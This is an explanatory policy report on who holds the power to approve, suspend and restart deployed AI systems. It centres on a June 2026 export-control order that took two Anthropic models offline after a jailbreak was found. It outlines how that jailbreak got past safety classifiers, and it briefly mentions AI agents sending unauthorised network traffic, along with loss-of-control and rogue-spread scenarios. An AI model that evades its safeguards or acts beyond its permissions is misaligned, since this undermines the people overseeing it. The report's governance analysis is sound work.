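# Who can stop a deployed AI system when approval and suspension powers sit in different agencies

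## The separate powers to approve, suspend, recall and restart

Governments control dangerous products at two points. A public body may have to approve a medicine before it goes on sale, or an airliner before it carries passengers. Once the product is in use, a public body may have stop power, the legal authority to order a halt, a limit or a recall. Sometimes one agency holds both powers. Often different agencies hold them, and the power to stop a product may then lie with officials who have never examined it rather than with those who know it best.

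This old division of powers now applies to artificial intelligence. No US agency has to approve a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, before the public can use it. Yet in June 2026 a US export-control order led the company Anthropic to take two such models offline for 18 days. Who holds which power determines whether such arrangements stop dangerous systems quickly and for good reasons, and whether they let safe ones back into use on clear terms.

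### Six steps in a stop

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that stopping an AI system is an institutional practice, not the single act that the term "kill switch" suggests, and that law has to settle who may intervene, on what evidence, and how operation resumes. The practice has six steps. Someone notices a danger, and someone assesses how serious it is. Someone decides that use should stop, someone with legal authority issues the order, and someone (usually the company running the product) carries it out. The last step is to decide whether the product may go back into use and what test it has to pass first.

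Each step can belong to a different body. US workplace-safety law, as Perez describes it, comes close to that extreme. An inspector who finds an imminent danger in a plant cannot close the plant, but can warn the employer and the workers and recommend action to the Secretary of Labor. The Secretary may then ask a federal district court for an order. The plant's operators carry out the shutdown, and the court has to leave them room to do it in an orderly way, because abruptly halting a chemical process can cause the release that the shutdown is meant to prevent.

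In aviation, a single agency holds more of these powers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, grounded it in March 2019 after two crashes, and cleared it to return to service in November 2020. The grounding order had no end date, and the fleet flew again only after the FAA had specified the corrective work each aircraft needed before its next flight. However, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that the FAA had let the manufacturer check its own aircraft at the approval stage.

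In AI, the people who check systems are further removed from the people who can give orders. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outside evaluators can examine a model and warn about it but cannot halt it. The US government's testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has no power to stop a model either. This is common abroad too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts nine dedicated AI regulators. Five of them, including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the German, Indian and Australian safety institutes, have no enforcement powers.

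Even inside one company, people can notice a problem before they assess it properly. In May 2026 OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under test. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the engineers did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

### Suspension, withdrawal and recall

A suspension temporarily halts use while officials examine a danger, whereas a withdrawal ends an approval for good, usually after a hearing. Under the US *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), the health secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately on finding an imminent hazard to public health, or withdraw it after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

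Neither measure touches the pills that people already have at home. That takes a recall, the removal or repair of products in users' hands. In the regulations of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, reproduces, a recall is something a firm does. It removes or corrects a product that the agency considers illegal and would otherwise take legal action against. The firm may act on its own initiative, at the agency's request, or under an order where a statute authorises one, according to the FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions*. (The FDA also uses the phrase "market withdrawal", for a firm taking back a product over a minor violation or none at all. This has nothing to do with ending an approval.)

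A software recall can be far milder than a suspension. In December 2023 the federal car-safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. The remedy, Perez notes, was a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road. But a recall can also have much the same effect as a suspension, since the European Union's AI Act counts disabling the use of an AI system as a recall.

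### Losing a permission and breaking a prohibition

A party is easiest to stop if it needed permission to begin. Once a regulator withdraws that permission, continuing is illegal, and nobody has to prove any further wrongdoing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has an especially clear version of this power over licences for exporting and importing nuclear equipment and material. Its *Revocation, suspension, and modification* rule lets it suspend or revoke a licence for any condition that would have justified refusing the licence originally.

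A permit-based stop also gives the regulator control over the restart. When California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise, for instance, the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date and made reinstatement depend on the department's satisfaction.

The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the general statute on how US agencies make decisions, entitles permit holders to written notice and a chance to comply before an agency begins proceedings to suspend or withdraw a licence. The Act makes exceptions for wilful misconduct and for cases where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. A regulator facing an emergency will rely on the second exception.

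If a company never needed a permit, officials cannot stop it by withdrawing one. They need a prohibition-based stop, which means showing that the company is breaking some separate law or that an emergency statute covers the case. Danger alone is not enough, because the Administrative Procedure Act bars an agency from imposing any sanction outside its delegated jurisdiction. These powers vary a good deal in strength. The workplace inspector has to go through a court, but Perez explains that the Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator issue its own order for up to sixty days when a lawsuit would be impracticable.

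Officials have to use whatever prohibition already exists, which may cover more or less than the danger. The June 2026 order barred only foreign nationals from using the two models, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

Permits avoid that problem, but they require somebody to examine every product beforehand, including the many harmless ones. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls such a system approval regulation, and uses the FAA, the FDA and the NRC as models for applying it to frontier AI. The US government has so far declined to adopt this approach. Executive Order 14,409, signed in June 2026, provides for voluntary early access to frontier models. Perez stresses that it expressly authorises no mandatory licensing.

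### Four ways to divide the powers

An agency that can both approve and stop a product has the approval file and the expertise, but stopping the product may mean admitting that its own approval was wrong. If another body holds the power to stop it, the officials there have no approval to defend but usually know less about the product.

Several bodies may also each approve a different aspect of a service and have the power to stop that aspect. Any one of them can then halt the service by refusing, while a restart may need all of them to agree.

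In some fields, an agency can stop a system even though none has to approve it first. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026 and Congress has not enacted, would set up this arrangement for AI. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) explains as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend.

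Real systems fit these patterns only roughly:

- **Drugs** come closest to one agency with both powers, since the FDA approves them and can withdraw approval, but the statute reserves immediate suspension to the health secretary personally.
- **Robotaxis** in California have several approvers, with the Department of Motor Vehicles permitting the driverless cars and the Public Utilities Commission the passenger service, but the federal car-safety regulator can also order a recall of vehicles it never approved.
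- **The electricity grid** has state and federal bodies that license plants and a Secretary of Energy who can issue emergency orders, though that emergency power serves mainly to make plants run, not to stop them.
- **Frontier models** in the United States have no approver, and the 2026 stop came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, although BIS acted by imposing a licence requirement, which makes even this case partly a matter of permits.

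### Model weights and hosted access

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adopts a definition of "frontier model" that covers general-purpose models matching or exceeding the most advanced ones of the day, so the models that qualify change as the technology does. Training such a model produces its weights, an enormous set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights are stored as an ordinary file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model.

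Many developers never release that file. They keep the weights on computers they own or rent, and people use the model over the internet. This arrangement, called hosted access, allows partial stops as well as total ones. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) write that a developer can block particular users, cap how often people use the model, filter its outputs or remove features, forbid certain applications, or shut the model down. They limit the scheme to models whose developer controls access because they consider such restrictions "largely unenforceable" on openly released models.

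If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and an order to the developer does nothing to the copies already made. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that there is then no company in which to place a supervisor. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly argues that shutting systems down in an emergency is relatively straightforward while they are contained in data centres, but that if a rogue system has spread, the authorities first have to find the hardware it is running on.

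Even with hosted access, however, stopping the model does not guarantee that its effects stop. An AI agent acts through tools such as email or payment accounts, and Perez warns that instructions it has already issued may still take effect after the underlying model stops responding.

### Missed stops and mistaken stops

A missed stop is a failure to halt something dangerous, and a mistaken stop is an order to halt something safe enough to continue. Both terms depend on the actual danger, regardless of what officials knew at the time or whether they followed the law.

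People can fail to stop a machine even when all of them have the authority to do so. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat; he died ten days later. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which any of them was free to use.

A mistaken stop can also hurt people outside the company that loses revenue. O'Brien and colleagues caution that shutting down a model can break the applications that other firms have built on it, and that in certain industries this could lead to deaths. A mistaken stop does more harm when more people rely on the model.

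An agency can lower the risk of leaving a dangerous system running by accepting a higher risk of suspending a safe one, or the reverse. Taking time to gather evidence can reduce both risks, but the danger continues in the meantime. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX before anyone had established why the aircraft were crashing. China acted on 11 March 2019, the European regulator on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March, and later findings of a design flaw supported their decisions. The groundings came soon after the second crash but more than four months after the first, in October 2018. The two crashes killed 346 people.

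Fair process also takes time, and a court may block a stop if the agency skimps on it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster of 2010, the US Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked it, Perez recounts, because the department had not justified its assumption that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The court did not find that the rigs were safe. The department withdrew the order and issued a second one to the same effect. Whether a stop is lawful is a separate question from whether it is necessary.

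Emergency statutes often resolve this conflict by allowing the halt first and holding the hearing afterwards. This favours speed but harms the halted party, and the harm grows with every day that the restart decision is delayed. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company frameworks and found a binding stop requirement in seven. None of the forty specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

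## How an export-control letter took two frontier models offline in June 2026

The US government had no such restart rule when it forced Anthropic's two newest models offline on 12 June 2026. It had an executive order, issued ten days earlier, that relied on companies to volunteer. It also had export law, which Congress had written mainly for goods, software and technical know-how.

### The voluntary review ordered on 2 June

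On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gives several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities (roughly, how well they can find and exploit weaknesses in software). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier version would have allowed 90 days, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, but the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness.

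Neither CAISI nor BIS appears in the order. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the standards institute that houses CAISI. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* describes the order as dividing responsibility for testing among national-security organisations instead of putting CAISI at the centre.

The order creates no mandatory licence, but it leaves existing agency powers unchanged, and BIS could already require licences for exports. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order's wording.

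Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the agencies' 1 August deadline for setting up the voluntary review. The company had nonetheless let officials test its work, and was already giving CAISI voluntary access to its systems the year before, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch date several times and that the government did not object.

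That is some way short of an approval, and it left Anthropic with no permit that an agency could suspend.

### Three days from launch to shutdown

The two products share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. The company offered it only to vetted organisations, for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for everyone and carried much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen for harmful requests and block the model from answering them.

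Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got round those safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what happened next as partly an accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

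Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic then got. An official told Axios that the administration spoke with the company for hours early on Friday, trying to get it to pull the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, relaying a Politico report, describes an effort of around 24 hours involving Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A source at Anthropic instead described a call at 1 pm on Friday that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no details of the threat. Both versions could be partly true if one side saw the early conversations as an ultimatum and the other saw them as a technical discussion.

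The models were still running when the deadline passed. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Lutnick, the kind BIS uses to tell an individual company that it now needs a licence for a given export. Anthropic would need a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, gave no reasons and set no end date, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Bloomberg's report on the letter in the News Times.

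"Foreign person" includes people living in the United States who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents, so the requirement applied to many domestic users and some of Anthropic's staff. Because the company could not sort its users by nationality, it had switched both models off for everyone by about 10 pm.

Requests and a deadline had achieved nothing, but the legally binding letter led to a worldwide shutdown in under five hours. Anthropic could comply that fast because both models were available only as hosted services. Lutnick could act quickly because an is-informed letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation needs, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

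It is less clear when the process began. Counting from Jassy's conversation with Bessent, the government took about a day. But according to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch. If so, the process took longer than a day, because one agency had wanted a stop for some time but lacked the power to order it.

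### Eighteen days to a restart

In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic how to apply for a licence but not what was wrong or how to fix it.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials on Monday. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible at present for any model. On 18 June, four members of the U.S. House sent Lutnick a bipartisan letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking who in the administration would decide whether access could resume, on what criteria, and when.

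Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, for Mythos 5 only. He dropped the licence requirement where the users were organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place", but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had met the government's concerns. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list at any time.

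Mythos 5 came back first in this partial restart, even though it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. This is probably because officials could vet a hundred institutions by name, whereas Fable 5's safety depended on its safeguards holding against anyone who tried to get around them.

On 30 June Lutnick ended the requirement for both models. A licence was "no longer required", he wrote to Anthropic's chief compute officer, in a letter that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Fable returned to the public the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the commitments that Lutnick gave as his grounds:

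- Anthropic would look for security risks proactively and address them.
- It would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

All three are promises about how Anthropic will behave from now on, rather than tests that Fable had to pass, and one of them concerns models that did not yet exist. The company's own list of commitments also includes early government access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

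A Commerce Department spokesman presented the two weeks before the partial release as fast, and it was fast compared with the twenty-month grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. But before the 737 MAX returned, the FAA's list of corrective work let operators and the public see what had changed. With Fable, outsiders know what changed only because Anthropic described it.

When the restrictions ended, Lutnick posted that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No law required anyone to approve Fable 5, but the Commerce Department had used its power to stop the model to create an approval decision after deployment. The effect extended to OpenAI, which on 26 June released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners at the government's request, although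 it had received no comparable public order. One person familiar with the matter had already described the arrangement to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

### Who assessed the danger

The work of stopping and restarting the two models fell to the following people and bodies.

| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Approving the launch | Nobody; no law required it |
| Noticing a danger | Amazon's researchers; other companies then also called officials |
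| Assessing it | Unclear; BIS's head later pointed to CAISI |
| Deciding to stop | Lutnick, after talks that included Bessent and Cairncross |
| Issuing the order | The Commerce Department, using BIS's licensing power, under Lutnick's signature |
| Carrying it out | Anthropic, by disabling both models for all users |
| Deciding on the restart | Lutnick, in letters of 26 and 30 June |

The uncertain entry matters most for judging whether the government had good reasons. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had a chance to clear it up at the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. His prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), is about money and does not mention Anthropic. In it, he requests 38 new posts in the licensing unit to add engineers and technical experts who would make the assessments behind enforcement actions, which suggests that BIS lacks ample technical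 staff.

The committee raised the Anthropic letter anyway. According to S&P Global (2026), Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about Jassy's call to the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the call, but insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Jayapal then pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis. Kessler replied that another part of the Commerce Department handles assessments, and cited CAISI.

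That reply identifies the body responsible for assessing models, but it does not establish that CAISI assessed the Amazon jailbreak or recommended a stop in the day or so between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter. CAISI and BIS, which holds the stop power, belong to the same department and answer to the same Secretary, so CAISI could have reported to BIS about as directly as possible. The public still cannot tell whether CAISI did so.

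Kessler also confirmed that no other department formally reviewed the letter. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler explained that an is-informed letter does not need their sign-off. Lifting the licence requirement seems to have bypassed that review too, because Lutnick dropped the requirement rather than granting a licence. Other agencies may have had a say informally. Bessent and Cairncross joined the talks before the letter, and Lutnick cited "alignment across the US Government" in his post on the restart.

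The available first-hand account of CAISI's part in the restart is Anthropic's. In its post of 30 June, the company reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old safeguards and the new ones, and that they "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If that summary is fair, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate, which is awkward for the government. But Anthropic does not give the date of either test, the methods, the number of attempts or any results, and it had an obvious interest in a favourable verdict. Safeguards that are extraordinarily strong by the industry's standards may also be too weak for a model of this kind.

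Kessler described the restrictions to the committee as a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). That implies there were no such standards when Lutnick signed the letter. The Financial Times reported that CAISI and the NSA would play a crucial role in setting the standards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

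### The government's account and Anthropic's

The government never published its evidence, so its case is known only from officials' remarks. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, gave the fullest account on X that weekend. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, he said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks compared what the jailbreak unlocked to a working cyber weapon. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and claimed that a fast fix or pause would have prevented the affair.

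Anthropic says there was very little to fix and called the order disproportionate, though it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process. On 12 June it described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and repair any flaws. It said the flaws found were few, minor and already known. On 30 June it acknowledged that in one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

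Anthropic then checked whether other models could do the same. Several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tried eight models on the exploit demonstration, and all of them reproduced it, down to the small and cheap Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending a system would normally ask.

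The two sides were to some extent measuring different things. Anthropic measured what this jailbreak had produced, while officials seem to have been more worried about what the model could do without its safeguards. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national-security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On that reasoning, a small weakness in Fable's safeguards is more alarming than the same weakness in a less capable model, because the next person to exploit it might get much more than this jailbreak produced.

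This worry is reasonable, and Anthropic's tests on other models do not resolve it. How serious it is depends on how much the technique could unlock. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of behaviours. It reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable by 30 June. It had also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still reach nothing dangerous. Anthropic believed the Amazon technique had got only as far as this safety margin.

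The shutdown led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8 instead. As a result, Fable now refuses more harmless coding and debugging requests. Getting this fix may not have required taking the model away from hundreds of millions of people. A temporary block on all cybersecurity work, with the rest of the model still running, would have been a much smaller intervention.

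On the public evidence, the 12 June shutdown looks more like a mistake than a step that narrowly prevented harm. That evidence comes mostly from the company that received the letter, and a classified assessment could change this conclusion. But the government could easily have supported its decision, at least in outline, and did not.

A stop without published reasons also invites suspicion about its motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being labelled a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Rozenshtein notes that the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. None of this proves that officials acted out of spite.

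### From one jailbreak to a worldwide ban

The reported danger was a single technique for bypassing the safeguards on Fable 5. The licence requirement covered two models and every foreign person, including citizens of allied countries. The shutdown that followed also cut off Americans.

Nationality explains the last of these expansions. The inclusion of Mythos 5 is harder to explain by the jailbreak, because Mythos never had the extra safeguards that were flawed in Fable. Officials had a separate complaint about Mythos. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to get access to an earlier version, and the company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera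 and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

Lutnick's later language fits this second worry. In his letter of 26 June, he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", an export-control term for the risk that a product ends up with the wrong customer. Officials may therefore have had two concerns, one about safeguards and one about customers, and addressed both with a single unexplained order. That would make it hard for anyone, including Anthropic, to know what remedy would be sufficient.

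Five U.S. senators argued in a 3 August letter to the administration that if customers at home and abroad can lose access to American models without notice, they will hedge by adopting Chinese ones (U.S. Senate, 2026).

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

No statute gave the Commerce Department the power to shut down AI models as such, so Lutnick had to justify stopping them under export law. The AI Kill Switch Act, which is still a bill, was introduced a month later. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Combined with the general definition of an export, these grounds form a four-step argument.

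1. Under 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are such technologies.
2. Under 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), part of the export regulations, BIS can inform a company that it needs a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk of the item reaching a military-intelligence user in certain countries. The two models carry that risk.
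3. Letting people use a model over the internet releases the model to them, so serving a user abroad is an export.
4. Releasing technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. This is called a deemed export, and it brings in foreign users on American soil.

Lawyers doubt the third step most. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS also said that using software through the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House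 passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS did not already have this authority.

The government could point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model, extracting some of the first model's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic itself has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Harvard Law Review argues that if laborious reconstruction does not count there, it is hard to see why it should count for a chatbot.

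Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that a model's answer may itself be the export. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could cover an answer from Fable that helps somebody build a controlled hacking tool. This avoids the problem of release, since the user receives the answer. But it would support a ban on certain outputs more easily than a ban on all foreign use, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves. To justify the broader ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers, which is also at issue in the dispute over the jailbreak.

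The weights would have been a much easier target for export controls, because they clearly count as technology under the law. But controlling them would not have affected ordinary users, who never receive the weights. It would mainly have kept Anthropic's foreign employees away from the model, possibly including people the company needed for the repair.

The second step is also weak because the rule on military-intelligence users applies to a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick used it to restrict people of other nationalities too, including Canadians and Koreans. BIS normally uses is-informed letters to restrict particular transactions, such as sales of advanced chips to specific Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. Mayer Brown does acknowledge that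 the models' reported offensive abilities provide some factual basis for finding a risk from foreign military-intelligence services.

The four House members cited the next paragraph of the same statute, 4817(b)(2), and asked whether Lutnick had followed it. They read it as requiring an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology for control. In his July testimony, Kessler contrasted is-informed letters with licence applications. That does not quite answer the House members' question, which was about the procedure for bringing a new technology under control in the first place.

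Opinions on the whole argument range from Rozenshtein, who found the legal framework at least "facially plausible", to Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Having another agency stop the models would not obviously have helped. The Treasury can use its sanctions powers against cloud services, as it has done with Russia, but the statute behind those powers forbids controls on "informational materials". The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

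On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. It asked a judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. The restrictions ended a week later, and Legion dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. As a result, no judge ruled on whether remote use of a model is an export.

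Anthropic had reason to settle with officials rather than fight them. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. In their letter of 3 August, nearly five weeks after the restrictions were lifted, the senators still had to ask which laws the administration would rely on next time and how a company could appeal.

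## The case for giving one agency both powers

Before Fable 5 launched, no agency had decided whether it was safe enough to release or set out what would justify withdrawing it. Congress could address this by making a single agency responsible for approving each frontier model before release, suspending it if it later proved dangerous, and deciding when it could return.

### What an approving agency already knows

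The staff of an agency that has approved a model have read the developer's test results, have probably run their own tests, and know which safeguards the approval relied on. If a researcher later reports a way around one of those safeguards, the agency can check whether it tested that kind of attack, how the model behaved with its safeguards off, and whether the remaining protections would hold. A separate agency with the power to suspend the model would have to get this information from the approving agency or from the developer, which has an interest in keeping the model deployed.

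The agency can also use approval to settle in advance what would justify a stop. A permit could be conditional on there being no known universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons, and could require the developer to report one within a day. Such a jailbreak would then be sufficient grounds for a stop. The permit could also specify a proportionate response, such as switching off answers about biology while the rest of the model keeps running. Clear triggers reduce missed stops, and also mistaken ones, because an agency would struggle to justify a stop for a reason not on its own list.

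However, detailed conditions go out of date quickly. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, would rather license expert evaluators than write technical standards into law, because capabilities and best practices change. Conditions in individual permits partly avoid this problem, because an agency can revise them for each new model without going back to Congress.

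Responsibility for a delay is also easier to establish when one agency holds both powers. If that agency leaves a model running for three weeks after a credible warning, legislators know whom to question. When one agency assesses the danger and another orders the suspension, each can blame the other.

The agency can also require a suspended model to pass its approval test again before restarting. The developer then knows what it has to fix, and outsiders can compare the new result with the old one. In June, by contrast, Lutnick lifted the restrictions in return for promises about Anthropic's future conduct. However, if a model passed the test and then turned out to be dangerous, the test missed something, and a second pass proves little unless the agency has updated the test to check for that failure.

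### Amodei's comparison with aviation

Two days before the government stopped his company's models, Dario Amodei called for a legal power to do so. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He wants regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA. Models above a computing threshold would undergo mandatory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If a model fell short, its release should be "blocked or reversed". A government agency or private organisations under government inspection could do the testing.

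Anthropic previously asked for much less. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 the risks were too poorly defined for good rules, so the company focused on laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices. He now considers the risks proven, mainly by the hacking abilities of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. He adds that stricter rules may be needed if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

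The company's detailed proposal is looser than the comparison with aviation suggests. Under the *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay, a developer, unlike an aircraft manufacturer, could release its product without waiting for permission. An agency would review the developer's safety documents and the reports of independent evaluators, and could act if it found one of four violations:

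1. The developer has not completed or published the required documents and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards working.

The agency could then pursue fines, bar the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary with the same title as the essay, this authority would go beyond current law and the proposals then in Congress.

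Anthropic also proposes several ways to restrain the agency. The agency might have to sue for each remedy, with provisional orders available when a catastrophe is imminent. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its remedies in court on a fast track. When Anthropic asked for a statutory process on 12 June, it had already described what one might look like. Three days later, Rozenshtein likewise urged Congress to establish "meaningful standards and a defined process" if the federal government is going to switch models on and off.

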